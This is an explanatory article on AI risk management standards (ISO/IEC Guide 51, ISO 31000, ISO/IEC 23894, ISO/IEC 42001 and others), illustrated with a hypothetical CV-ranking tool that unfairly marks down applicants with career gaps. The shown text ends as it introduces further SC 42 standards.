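# Standards for AI risk management and the identification of AI-specific hazards

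## What a hazard is, and the two meanings of risk

AI risk management means finding out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do damage, judging how likely and how bad that damage would be, reducing it, and keeping a record of the process. Standards bodies, regulators and governments have published many documents on how to do this, most of them since 2023. These documents take much of their basic vocabulary from older work on product safety and corporate management. This borrowing is mostly useful, but it creates one serious problem because the older work gives the word "risk" two different meanings, and the documents on AI use both.

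A standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, test, describe or manage something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the best-known international ones. Both are federations of national bodies, which send experts to technical committees and vote on the drafts. Their joint committee on AI is SC 42. The European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee is JTC 21. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

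The uses of a standard depend on whether it contains requirements or only guidance. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) sets out the convention that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks guidance. ISO 31000, on risk management in general, consists of guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it. ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, contains requirements, so an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. A harmonised standard also has legal weight. CEN or CENELEC writes it at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026),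 a draft numbered prEN 18228, is intended to become a harmonised standard for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems.

### From hazard to harm in a hiring tool

A hypothetical software company sells a tool for ranking job applicants. The tool scores each CV and shows recruiters a list with the highest scores on top. The company trained it on 60,000 past applications to large employers and the employers' decisions about whom to interview. A supermarket group buys the tool for its head-office jobs. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the supermarket group is the deployer. The group receives 2,000 applications a year for these jobs. Its recruiters used to skim all of them but now open only the top 200.

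The training data include very few people who had spent years away from paid work to raise children or look after a parent, and most of those few got no interview. As a result, the model has learned to give lower scores to CVs with long gaps, which nobody intended.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines the relevant terms for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm.

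In the hiring case, the hazard is the unrepresentative training data and the scoring pattern the tool learned from it. The hazard exists once training ends, even if the company never sells a licence, just as a bare live wire is a hazard in an empty house. The IEC (2013) dictionary gives electric shock, crushing, fire and drowning as examples of hazards. A skewed dataset is harder to picture, but it has the same place in the chain from hazard to harm. The hazardous situation begins when the supermarket group switches the tool on and a woman with four years out of work sends in her CV. The hazardous event occurs when the tool ranks her 640th, when a fair reading would have ranked her 90th. The harm is that she loses her chance of the job for a reason unrelated to her ability to do it.

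Strictly, though, a lost interview is not harm under Guide 51, because it is neither an injury nor damage to property or the environment. prEN 18228 keeps the Guide's definitions of hazard and risk but widens harm to include interference with fundamental rights. The rejected applicant counts as harmed only with some such addition. *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a post by Leone de Castris for the Alan Turing Institute, attributes the wording on fundamental rights to both Guide 51 and the AI Act, but the Guide's text contains no such wording.

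With rights added, the Guide's definition of risk fits the case well. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the probability depends on how much exposure there is to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Some made-up numbers show how these fit together. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 applicants have a long career gap, so exposure is 10%. The tool wrongly pushes 12 of those 200 below the cut-off, which is 6%. Recruiters also look at a random sample from the bottom of the list and rescue 3 of the 12, so 75% of the errors go through. Then

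0.10 × 0.06 × 0.75 = 0.0045,

or 9 wrongly rejected applicants in 2,000. The multiplication is one common way of doing it. Guide 51 has no formula and leaves open how to combine probability with severity, which needs a judgement of its own: missing one interview out of thirty is a smaller loss than missing the only suitable opening in town.

Distinguishing the links in the chain helps the company decide what to do, because each remedy acts on a particular link. Guide 51 ranks the remedies in a fixed order. Inherently safe design comes first, which here could mean retraining the model on many more applications from people with career gaps. Guards and protective devices come second, and the recruiters' random sample works somewhat like a guard. Information for users, such as a warning in the manual, comes last and may not replace the other measures. Design comes first because a change in the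 product itself is likely to keep working, whereas guards fail or people get round them, and users may ignore instructions.

The risk that remains after all this is called the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether it is tolerable. Guide 51, which treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. This definition sets no numerical limit, so nine wrongly rejected applicants a year might look tolerable to the supermarket group and outrageous to a court.

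The Guide uses "safe" to mean protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, although the public tends to take it to mean protected from all hazards. A company that never noticed the career-gap pattern could therefore call its tool safe in good faith. All the later steps in the process, including the arithmetic, cover only hazards that somebody has already found.

ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 text in July 2025, so it is still current. In early 2026 IEC added a supplement, Guide 127, for settings in which people, machines and their surroundings work together to reduce risk, but the definitions above have not changed.

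### Risk as harm and risk as uncertainty

ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ERA's *Risk*, a glossary page of the EU's railway agency, reproduces the definition's notes. An effect is a deviation from what was expected, and it can be positive, negative or both. People usually describe a risk by its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood. A "risk source" is thus similar to a hazard but broader, because it can also lead to something good. ISO 31073, the current risk vocabulary (ISO, 2022), describes uncertainty as a complete or partial lack of information and calls it the root source of risk.

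| | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | ISO 31000 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is | the combination of the probability of harm and its severity | the effect of uncertainty on objectives |
| It can be positive | no | yes |
| It starts from | a hazard | a risk source |
| It matters to | whoever or whatever could suffer the harm | the organisation whose objectives are at stake |

The last row causes most of the trouble. Organisations record their risks in a risk register, which lists each risk, its size and the plan for dealing with it. If the software company counts interference with rights as harm and draws up a register for the hiring tool under each definition, it gets two rather different registers.

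| What could happen | Register under ISO 31000 | Register under Guide 51, with rights added |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters finish a shortlist in two days, down from ten | An opportunity: more sales | No entry |
| The cloud supplier doubles its prices | A threat to profit | No entry |
| Good applicants with career gaps fall below the cut-off and sue | A threat: legal costs, lost customers | A risk to the applicants |
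| The same applicants never find out why they failed | A much smaller threat | A risk to the applicants, no smaller than before |
| The company insures itself against discrimination claims | The threat shrinks | No change |

Insurance shows the difference most clearly, because it is a sensible step for the company but does nothing for the woman in place 640. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) replaces ISO 31000's term "risk treatment" with "risk mitigation" because treatment includes transferring a risk to someone else or simply accepting it, and neither reduces the harm. The paper takes its sequence of stages from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content, because Guide 51 offers more targeted guidance where the main aim is to protect human life and physical integrity. The paper covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems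 that can do a wide range of tasks. Its argument applies to a hiring tool, which seldom endangers life or limb, only if one first widens the definition of harm.

Under ISO 31000, an organisation chooses its own objectives, so the rejected applicant appears in the register in her own right only if the software company's managers make fair treatment of applicants one of them. Under a harm-based definition, she is included whatever they choose. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, encourages such objectives by advising organisations to consider how their systems could affect equitable outcomes, privacy, employment and human rights. It also suggests comparing an AI system with whatever it replaces. This is useful because tired recruiters skimming 2,000 CVs have biases too, and a register that lists only the tool's harms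 has no obvious place for an improvement on their decisions.

Leone de Castris calls the two outlooks "organisational" and "product safety", and warns that the methods for making a product work as intended may differ from those for keeping it from harming people. For example, if the company intended the hiring tool to reproduce the choices of experienced recruiters, and it does so faithfully, then it works as intended but also repeats their discrimination.

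The people who write standards know that "risk" has two meanings. ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) referred readers to Guide 51 for safety matters, where risk management centres on preventing and reducing harm. According to a note in ISO/IEC 23894, the two meanings "can often cause confusion" for anyone trying to run a process that conforms to a standard. Translation adds to the confusion, and CEN and CENELEC issue their standards in English, French and German. According to IEC's dictionary entry *risk* (2013), the French *risque* can mean the potential source of harm as well as the combination of probability and severity, so it covers both "hazard" and "risk" in English.

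ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 31000. ISO's catalogue entry for it, *Risk management*, lists it as a committee draft, an early version on which national bodies comment. The comment period closed on 1 March 2026. The 2018 definition stands until the new edition appears.

### A shared vocabulary for AI, and a rival meaning of "hazard"

The terms for the parts of an AI system come from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI concepts and terminology. ISO 31000 and Guide 51 have no such terms. ISO/IEC 23894 takes its AI terms and the stages of an AI system's life cycle from ISO/IEC 22989. prEN 18228 takes the term "continuous learning" from the same standard, where it means training that continues in steps while the system is in operation.

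Such a definition can change what a company looks for. If the hiring tool keeps learning from the recruiters' clicks, a hazard can appear months after the last test before sale. The model stays fixed if training stops at the sale, so the company can concentrate on changes around it. Engineers who use "learning" loosely could misunderstand each other about which case they mean.

The shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, does not settle which meaning of risk to use, and Leone de Castris groups it with ISO 31000. Not every standard adopts the whole vocabulary; prEN 18228 takes its definition of "AI system" from the AI Act, which it has to support.

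The 2022 edition also predates the boom in generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment, defines terms including foundation model (a model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks), large language model, prompt and token. It also describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant material before it writes an answer. The supplier of the hiring tool would need these terms if it added written summaries of each candidate, probably generated by another company's foundation model. Voting on the draft ended on 17 November 2025. The European catalogue lists the amendment as unpublished, with a date in March 2027, and the 2022 definitions remain in use. ISO/IEC began work on a second amendment in October 2025.

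The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines hazards differently from Guide 51. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and an incident as a case in which an AI system has actually led to harm. In the Guide's terms, such an event is a hazardous event, and such a circumstance is often a hazardous situation. The underlying source of harm, which the Guide calls a hazard, may not appear separately in the OECD's definition.

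Suppose a recruiter at the supermarket group spots the odd ranking an hour before the rejection letters go out, and stops them. Under the OECD's definition, that near miss is a hazard. Under Guide 51, it is a hazardous event whose harm someone avoided, and the hazard remains in the model, where it could affect the next vacancy. The two definitions also produce different counts. If forty employers use a tool built on one flawed dataset, a safety engineer would count one hazard, while someone collecting near misses under the OECD's definition could record forty. The OECD's definition suits people who collect reports of things going wrong, since those reports describe events, but Guide 51's is more useful to a provider who has to remove the source of harm.

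Writers on AI also mix the levels in other ways. The table at the end of Leone de Castris's post lists as AI hazards both "damage to property", which is a harm under Guide 51, and "discriminatory and harmful outputs", which look more like hazardous events. Anyone who uses a published list of AI hazards therefore has to check whether each item is a hazard, a hazardous event or a harm.

### What makes a hazard specific to AI

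Many things can go wrong with the hiring tool that have little to do with AI, such as a server failing or a thief stealing a laptop full of CVs. An AI-specific hazard arises from how an AI system is built, trained or used. A rough test for one is to imagine replacing the model with a clerk who scores CVs from a printed sheet. If the sheet had a line "career gap: minus five points", the employer would have the same unfair outcome, but someone would have written that line, and anyone could read it and cross it out.

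The model has no such line. Its behaviour comes from the data, so a fault in the data becomes a fault in the behaviour without any one person deciding on it. Leone de Castris points out that poor-quality data can lead to inaccurate or discriminatory outputs, and an attacker can also corrupt the data on purpose, which is known as data poisoning. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends involving outside stakeholders partly because they can help identify situations in which the people behind the data are outliers. For example, someone who has returned to work after years of caring for a parent would probably have asked early on about career gaps.

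Conditions also change after training, sometimes so much that the training data no longer represent them. Engineers call this drift, and it leads the model to make more errors even though the model itself has not changed. If the supermarket group starts to recruit for jobs that did not exist when the company collected its 60,000 applications, the scores may mean very little. The numbers in a risk calculation become outdated for the same reason. The 6% error rate in the example applies to a particular pool of applicants at a particular time, and a new technology may have hardly any history from which to estimate such a rate.

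Opacity makes both problems harder to see. A recruiter who gets a score of 41 out of 100 cannot tell what produced it, and often the engineers cannot either. This undermines even safe design, the measure that Guide 51 ranks highest. Suppose the company deletes employment dates from the CVs before the model reads them. The model may still infer a gap from the year of graduation and the number of jobs, and the company could not see this from the score. It would have to test the model on applicants with and without gaps to find out whether the change had worked.

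Human supervision is a common safeguard, but Leone de Castris notes that the supervisor's skill and attention span can also be sources of risk. ISO/IEC 23894 mentions the loss of expertise where AI increasingly supports human decisions. At the supermarket group, recruiters who open the top 200 CVs and a random sample from the bottom of the list get less practice in judging applicants than they did when they skimmed all 2,000. In the calculation above, they rescued 3 of the 12 wrongly rejected applicants. If they come to trust the ranking and stop checking the random sample, they rescue none, and the yearly figure rises from 9 to 12 even though the model hasn't changed.

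## ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, the general guidance on risk management, to AI. SC 42 wrote it, and the first edition came out in February 2023 (ISO, 2023). It is meant for any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the European edition, reproduces the 2023 text unchanged. The standards bodies of 34 countries had to adopt it by August 2024 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Its status as a European standard does not by itself give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

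### What it adds to ISO 31000

The clauses follow the numbering of ISO 31000. Clause 4 covers principles, clause 5 the framework (how an organisation builds risk management into the way it runs), and clause 6 the process itself. SC 42 added text only where it thought AI needed some. Table 1 lists ISO 31000's eight principles with the implications of AI for each, and three have the entry "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". These are the principles that risk management should be part of all activities, structured and comprehensive, and adapted to each organisation's situation. Clause 5 adds even less, and eight of its subclauses consist of a single sentence referring the reader to the matching part of ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 23894 is a 26-page supplement to ISO 31000, so a company needs both documents.

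The supplements are most useful where an assumption of ordinary risk management does not hold for AI. ISO 31000 tells organisations to use the best available information, including historical information. With AI there may be little history, so CEN-CENELEC's text advises developers to keep track of how others use their systems. Contracts or intellectual property rights can prevent this, in which case the developer should record the restriction in its risk process. For example, the supermarket group might refuse to tell the software company whom it hired. The company then could not learn how the people it ranked low might have done, and it should record that gap.

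One ISO 31000 principle is that risks change with an organisation's surroundings. ISO/IEC 23894 adds, in Table 1, that an AI system may also change through continuous learning, and that customers' expectations and the law shift. For the principle of involving stakeholders, it suggests that outsiders can help define fairness criteria, identify bias and point out where a system needs human oversight.

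Clause 5 also has checklists on an organisation's circumstances. One practical item is the rights to training data from third parties. For example, the employers who supplied the 60,000 past applications may have permitted only some uses. Another is whether a system that keeps learning can still meet the guarantees in its maker's contracts. A third is that ready-made tools and libraries let people build AI systems without fully understanding them.

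### The process in clause 6

Organisations should run the process at several levels, from overall strategy down to single projects. Clause 6 emphasises the project level because some AI technologies are complex, opaque and unpredictable. Project teams should then report what they learn to higher levels. If the hiring team discovers the career-gap pattern, senior managers need to know, since the company may have trained another product on the same data.

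Communication and consultation come first in the clause. An AI system can affect more people than its developers foresaw. The software company might think of its customers and their applicants but forget the 60,000 earlier applicants whose CVs it used for training.

The next step is to define the scope, the context and the risk criteria, which are used to judge how much a risk matters. The organisation should also draw up an inventory of where it develops or uses AI. The company would list the hiring tool and any AI its own staff use, and state what the tool is for. It must also choose its criteria. Its managers might decide, for example, that the tool should wrongly keep no more than 2% of applicants with career gaps off the shortlist.

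Risk assessment begins with identification, which AZSTAND's *AZS ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the Azerbaijani edition, divides into the five parts below. The right-hand column applies them to the hiring tool.

| What to identify | In the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Assets and their value | The training data, the model and the company's reputation; for applicants, their privacy and their job prospects |
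| Risk sources | Too few people with career gaps in the training data |
| Potential events and outcomes | The tool ranks a strong applicant 640th |
| Controls | Recruiters check a random sample from the bottom of the list |
| Consequences | She loses her chance of the job, and the company may face a claim |

It makes sense to look at controls before estimating risk, because the estimate depends on them. In the running example, the tool wrongly puts 12 of 200 applicants with career gaps below the cut-off, and the recruiters reinstate 3 of them.

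Risk analysis then covers the consequences and their likelihood. The company has to judge how much a lost interview matters and estimate how often one occurs, which here is 9 in 200, or 4.5%. Risk evaluation compares the result with the criteria. Since 4.5% is above the 2% limit, the company has to act.

Risk treatment means choosing among options, then preparing and carrying out a plan. Suppose the company retrains the model and the error rate for this group falls from 6% to 2%. The tool now puts 4 of the 200 below the cut-off, and the recruiters reinstate 1, leaving 3, or 1.5%. The plan should name who retrains the model and by when. Monitoring and review would include repeating the test after each update and whenever the mix of applicants changes. For the last step, recording and reporting, the company would keep the estimates, the reasons for the 2% limit and the test results, and send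 its managers a summary.

The calculation depends heavily on that limit. If the managers had chosen 5%, the company could have gone through every step and left the model unchanged. ISO/IEC 23894 does not set an acceptable level of risk. Under clause 5, an organisation's governing body defines its risk appetite, meaning how much risk the organisation is willing to take. This is reasonable because the guidance has to serve makers of both film recommenders and surgical robots, and no single figure would suit both. But it means a company can follow the guidance carefully and still treat applicants badly.

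### Objectives and risk sources in the annexes

A company that uses ISO 31000's definition of risk needs to settle its objectives before it can list its risks. Annex A suggests eleven objectives that AI may affect. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a blog post by the American National Standards Institute, lists them: fairness, privacy, safety, security, robustness, maintainability, accountability, transparency and explainability, environmental impact, expertise in AI, and the supply and quality of training and test data. Fairness and privacy matter chiefly to the applicants, whereas the company needs expertise and good data to build anything at all. The annex is only informative, so the company may leave fairness out, and it could then overlook harm to applicants such as the woman in place 640.

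Annex B describes seven sources of risk. The table pairs each with an invented example from the hiring tool.

| Risk source | What can go wrong | In the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the environment | Developers cannot foresee every situation the system will meet | An applicant has a foreign qualification that never appeared in the training data |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | Nobody can tell why the system reached a decision | A recruiter cannot explain a score of 41 |
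| Level of automation | The person who must take over lacks time or attention | A recruiter has ten minutes to check the bottom of the list |
| Machine learning | The data are poor, unrepresentative or tampered with, or the system changes as it learns | The model marks down career gaps |
| System hardware | Parts fail, memory errors occur or the network slows down | A connection drops and fifty late CVs never get a score |
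| System life cycle | Developers or users design, test, update, reuse or retire the system badly | The group uses the head-office tool to choose warehouse staff |
| Technology readiness | A new technology has risks that nobody knows yet | The company switches to a kind of model with no record in hiring |

Some entries are less straightforward than their names suggest. Transparency means giving people suitable information about a system and the organisation behind it, whereas explainability means that people can understand the main factors in a decision. A company could publish a long manual and still have a model that nobody can explain. Too much of either can also cause problems. If the software company released its training data to be transparent, it would expose the CVs of 60,000 people. A mature technology is easier to assess than a new one, but people may become complacent about it.

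The life-cycle entry is the broadest. Annex B's example of reuse is a system built to recognise faces in social network photos and then used to look for criminal suspects in surveillance footage, which requires far greater precision. The entry also covers switching a system off, because an organisation can then lose knowledge it relied on. For example, after five years with the hiring tool, the supermarket group might have no recruiter left who can sort 2,000 CVs.

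In Guide 51's terms, unrepresentative data are a hazard, while an immature technology or a complex environment makes hazards harder to find. Annex B lists them all together under the broader term "risk source". The list would prompt the company to ask whether its data represent the people who will apply, but it doesn't mention career gaps, so someone would still have to think of those.

Annex C gives an example of how the risk process can fit the AI system life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989, from inception to retirement. The stages matter because the company has fewer choices as development proceeds. At inception it can still decide not to score employment history. During design and development it can check the data for missing groups, and during verification and validation it can compare the scores of CVs that are identical except for an employment gap. At deployment it has to check whether the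 supermarket group's applicants resemble those in its tests. Once the tool is in operation, the company depends on monitoring and on what its customer agrees to report.

### A similar list from occupational safety

Steimers and Schneider's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022) lists eight sources of risk, much like the list in Annex B. The paper came from a German institute for occupational safety and health and was published eleven months before the standard. It uses Guide 51's definition of risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) summarises the eight sources.

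| Steimers and Schneider | Closest heading in ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|
| Degree of automation and control | Level of automation (Annex B) |
| Complexity of the task and usage environment | Complexity of the environment (Annex B) |
| Transparency and explainability | Lack of transparency and explainability (Annex B) |
| System hardware | System hardware issues (Annex B) |
| Technological maturity | Technology readiness (Annex B) |
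| Fairness | Fairness (Annex A) |
| Privacy | Privacy (Annex A) |
| Security | Security (Annex A) |

Five of the eight have a close match in Annex B, and the other three appear in Annex A as objectives. Annex B also has headings for machine learning and the system life cycle, which match none of the eight.

The resemblance does not prove that SC 42 borrowed from the paper. The only documented link is that Steimers and Schneider, who drew up their risk sources from the research literature, compared them with the current work of SC 42's Working Group 3, as well as with work on quality assurance and certification. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) gives trustworthiness as that group's subject, and a group report from the same committee lists ISO/IEC 23894 beside documents on trustworthiness, robustness and bias. The group may therefore have been drafting the standard when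 Steimers and Schneider consulted its work. Similar headings, such as "Level of automation and control", also appear in ISO/IEC's *ISO IEC DTR 5469*, a draft report on AI in safety functions. All three documents may have drawn on ideas already common among specialists.

Steimers and Schneider also tested their list on fatal accidents, to see whether a risk assessment based on it would have covered the technical faults that investigators found. It mostly would have, but some accidents involved hardware weaknesses, which the list lacked, so they added these. This is a modest check, since the causes of the accidents were already known.

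The paper calls fairness a source of risk, which is a little odd because unfair treatment usually results from something else, such as skewed data. The standard seems clearer in treating fairness as an objective that several sources of risk can threaten. But the paper is much more specific about how to test for unfairness. It starts with the groups protected by German equal treatment law, including those based on gender, age and disability, and tells developers to add any others that the system might disadvantage. People with career gaps are not on the legal list, so the company would identify them only by following the second instruction.

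The paper then defines several measures of fairness, and whether a tool counts as fair can depend on which one is used. Statistical parity requires the tool to select the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to select the same share of the deserving members of each group. Suppose a fair reader of the 2,000 CVs would shortlist 30 of the 200 applicants with career gaps and 170 of the other 1,800. The tool shortlists 18 of those 30 and 153 of those 170, then fills the remaining 29 places with weaker applicants who have no gap.

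| | Career gap | No career gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 18 of 200 = 9% | 182 of 1,800 = 10.1% |
| Share of deserving applicants selected | 18 of 30 = 60% | 153 of 170 = 90% |

The tool looks nearly fair by the first measure but fails badly by the second, because applicants with gaps were stronger on average in this pool and the tool missed 12 of them. A company that listed "fairness" as an objective without specifying how to measure it would not know which result to go by.

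In their discussion of safety margins, Steimers and Schneider also warn that a score far from the cut-off normally suggests fairly high confidence, but only if the training data included plenty of similar examples. For the few people with long career gaps, a very low score may be a poor guide to how reliable the decision is. The company could therefore send unusual CVs to a recruiter whatever their score.

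### Does it protect the organisation or the people affected?

The case against ISO/IEC 23894 is that it protects the organisation more than the people its AI affects. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 to ISO 31000 because it gives better guidance on protecting people. The same reason counts against ISO/IEC 23894, which is built on ISO 31000. Some of the wording also supports this view. The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's text gives the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value", and clause 6 concerns the AI risks to which organisations "are exposed". The clearest example is in Annex B, where data that become unrepresentative lead to "risks to business objectives", although in the hiring example an applicant lost her chance of a job because of such data.

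The reply is that the text often covers other people. Clause 4 includes effects on stakeholders and the environment, and Table 1 mentions risks to individuals and societies as well as to the organisation. The checklists in clause 5 include stakeholders' expectations about privacy and fundamental rights. An organisation that took all this seriously would find the career-gap problem and talk to the people it affects.

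Both points are correct, but they do not fully answer the objection. A company that follows the guidance will consider the rejected applicant, but its own managers decide how much her loss counts against their other objectives. The European Commission asked for a separate standard for the AI Act, which is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights. SC 42 has since published ISO/IEC 42005, which it describes as guidance on assessing how AI systems may affect individuals, groups and society. That standard can help a company find and record such effects, but like ISO/IEC 23894, it is only guidance.

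An auditor cannot certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 23894, since it is only guidance. Buyers could easily think otherwise. For example, an online shop that sells the CEN-CENELEC edition shows a "Get Certified" box next to it, with sponsored listings for certification bodies. A supplier that advertises a certificate for ISO/IEC 23894 should have to explain what the auditor checked.

### No second edition yet

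SC 42's work programme, as published by ISO in June 2026, lists no second edition of the standard. The committee is instead covering newer technology in separate documents, including ISO/IEC TS 25568, a draft on risks in generative AI that had reached the committee stage. This would fill a gap in Annex B, which doesn't cover systems that invent facts or users who trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

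ISO/IEC 23894 refers to the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 by date, and under its rule for dated references only that edition applies. When the revised ISO 31000 is published, the AI guidance will therefore still refer to clauses of the superseded edition until SC 42 updates the guidance. This has already happened with its vocabulary, because it takes definitions from ISO Guide 73 of 2009, which ISO 31073 replaced in 2022.

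## ISO/IEC 42001 and the evidence an organisation must keep

Unlike ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an outside auditor can check. It was the first international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. ISO (2023) published the first edition in December of that year, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) has the same text. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard, so both the software company and the supermarket group could seek a certificate.

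### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which share their numbering and much of their wording with ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality. A company that already follows one of those standards can reuse much of its work. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, started on its AI management system by mapping the new requirements onto its existing systems for security, quality and other matters.

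Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes the clauses as a plan-do-check-act cycle, a common pattern in management standards. They are usually grouped like this:

| Stage | Clauses | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 Context, 5 Leadership, 6 Planning, 7 Support | Decides what the management system covers, adopts an AI policy, assigns roles, plans how to handle risks, and provides people and money |
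| Do | 8 Operation | Carries out the risk and impact assessments and the risk treatment it planned |
| Check | 9 Performance evaluation | Measures results, audits itself and reports to top management |
| Act | 10 Improvement | Corrects failures and removes their causes |

Suppose an internal audit at the software company finds that nobody tested the hiring tool for the career-gap problem after an update in June. Under clause 10, the company has to run the missing test, find out why the team skipped it (perhaps the engineer who used to run it had left), and check whether the same thing has happened with other products. It then has to fix the cause and check that the fix worked.

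ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk much as ISO 31000 does, as the "effect of uncertainty", but leaves out the words "on objectives". A note in clause 6 makes the organisation responsible for choosing a view of risk that suits its context, and mentions Guide 51's definition as one option. The company could therefore still choose the organisational meaning, but clause 6.1.2 requires it to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. Under either definition, the analysis must include the woman in place 640, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 could only recommend including her.

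### The hiring company's records

Clause 6 requires the company to design its processes for risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. Clause 8 requires it to carry them out at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. An auditor can therefore check whether the company followed the processes it designed.

The company should probably do the impact assessment before the other two, although its clause, 6.1.4, comes last, because the risk assessment has to take the results into account. The impact assessment covers how the tool's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. Dhiman describes it as necessary where a system could have a high impact, but clause 6.1.4 has no such threshold.

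Annex B, the guidance on the controls, suggests considering whether a system affects people's life opportunities, as a hiring tool does. It also suggests what to document, including the intended use, foreseeable misuse, good and bad effects, predictable failures, relevant demographic groups and the role of human oversight. The company might record that the tool speeds up shortlisting, that a customer could misuse it to choose warehouse staff, and that it may rank people with long career gaps too low. The annex mentions the specific needs of children, elderly people, people with impairments and workers, but not those of people returning to work after years of unpaid care.

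For the risk assessment, the company first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. In the running example, the limit is 2% of applicants with career gaps wrongly kept off the shortlist, and the measured figure is 4.5%. Clause 6.1.2 also requires a process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when the company repeats it. Repeating the process consistently matters because the figure depends on someone's judgement of which applicants the tool wrongly rejected. If two experienced recruiters judge the CVs one year without seeing the scores, and a single engineer judges them the next year with the scores on the screen, the figure could fall even if the tool had not improved.

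To treat the risk, the company decides to retrain the model and keep the recruiters' random check, which lowers the figure to 1.5%, or 3 wrongly rejected applicants out of 200. It compares its measures with the list in Annex A to see whether it has missed any, then writes a treatment plan. It gets the required approval from the designated managers for both the plan and the residual risk. That approval may be the most valuable record in the file, because it shows who accepted the remaining risk.

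| Step | Clauses | Records the company must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | 6.1.4 and 8.4 | The results of every assessment |
| Risk assessment | 6.1.2 and 8.2 | Information about the process; the results of every assessment |
| Risk treatment | 6.1.3 and 8.3 | Information about the process; the necessary controls; the statement of applicability; the results of every treatment |

The company must also keep evidence of staff competence, monitoring results, internal audits, management reviews and corrective actions. It has to publish hardly any of this. It can share the results of an impact assessment with interested parties, but it decides who they are, so a rejected applicant may never see the assessment that discusses people like her.

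### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure that changes a risk or keeps it at its present level. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine areas. The right-hand column below paraphrases one or more from each area as they might apply to the hiring tool.

| Area | Controls | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
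| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns about the tool |
| Resources | 5 | Document the 60,000 past applications used as data |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on applicants throughout the tool's life |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Set test criteria, monitor the tool in use and keep event logs |
| Data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality and meet them |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let applicants report unfair results |
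| Use of AI systems | 3 | Make sure that people use the tool for its intended purpose |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the company and the supermarket group |

None of the 38 controls is compulsory in every case. The organisation writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It may leave out a control because its risk assessment found it unnecessary or because no outside requirement calls for it. It must also add its own controls if the 38 are not enough. For example, the software company might send every CV with a gap of more than two years to a recruiter, whatever the CV's score.

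Some exclusions are easy to defend. If the supermarket group sought a certificate, it could exclude the control on documenting the design and development of AI systems, since it only buys them. Other exclusions deserve suspicion. The software company might exclude the control on intended use because its customers operate the tool, but its own impact assessment records that a customer could use the tool for warehouse jobs. A careful auditor who compared the exclusion with the assessment would notice the contradiction.

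A larger weakness is that organisations do not have to justify in the statement of applicability which parts of the Annex B guidance they follow. The first control on data requires only that the organisation define, document and carry out processes for managing its development data. Representativeness, meaning whether the training data resemble the cases the system will meet in use, is covered in the guidance on that control, not in the control itself. The software company could therefore include the control, write a good procedure on privacy and accuracy, and never count how many of its 60,000 applicants had career gaps. The control on data quality makes this omission harder to defend because its guidance also covers bias, but the company still sets the quality requirements.

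### Standards that supply the evidence

ISO/IEC 42001 tells an organisation to assess impacts, test its systems and inform people, but gives little detail on how to do so. Three other standards from SC 42 are meant to help.

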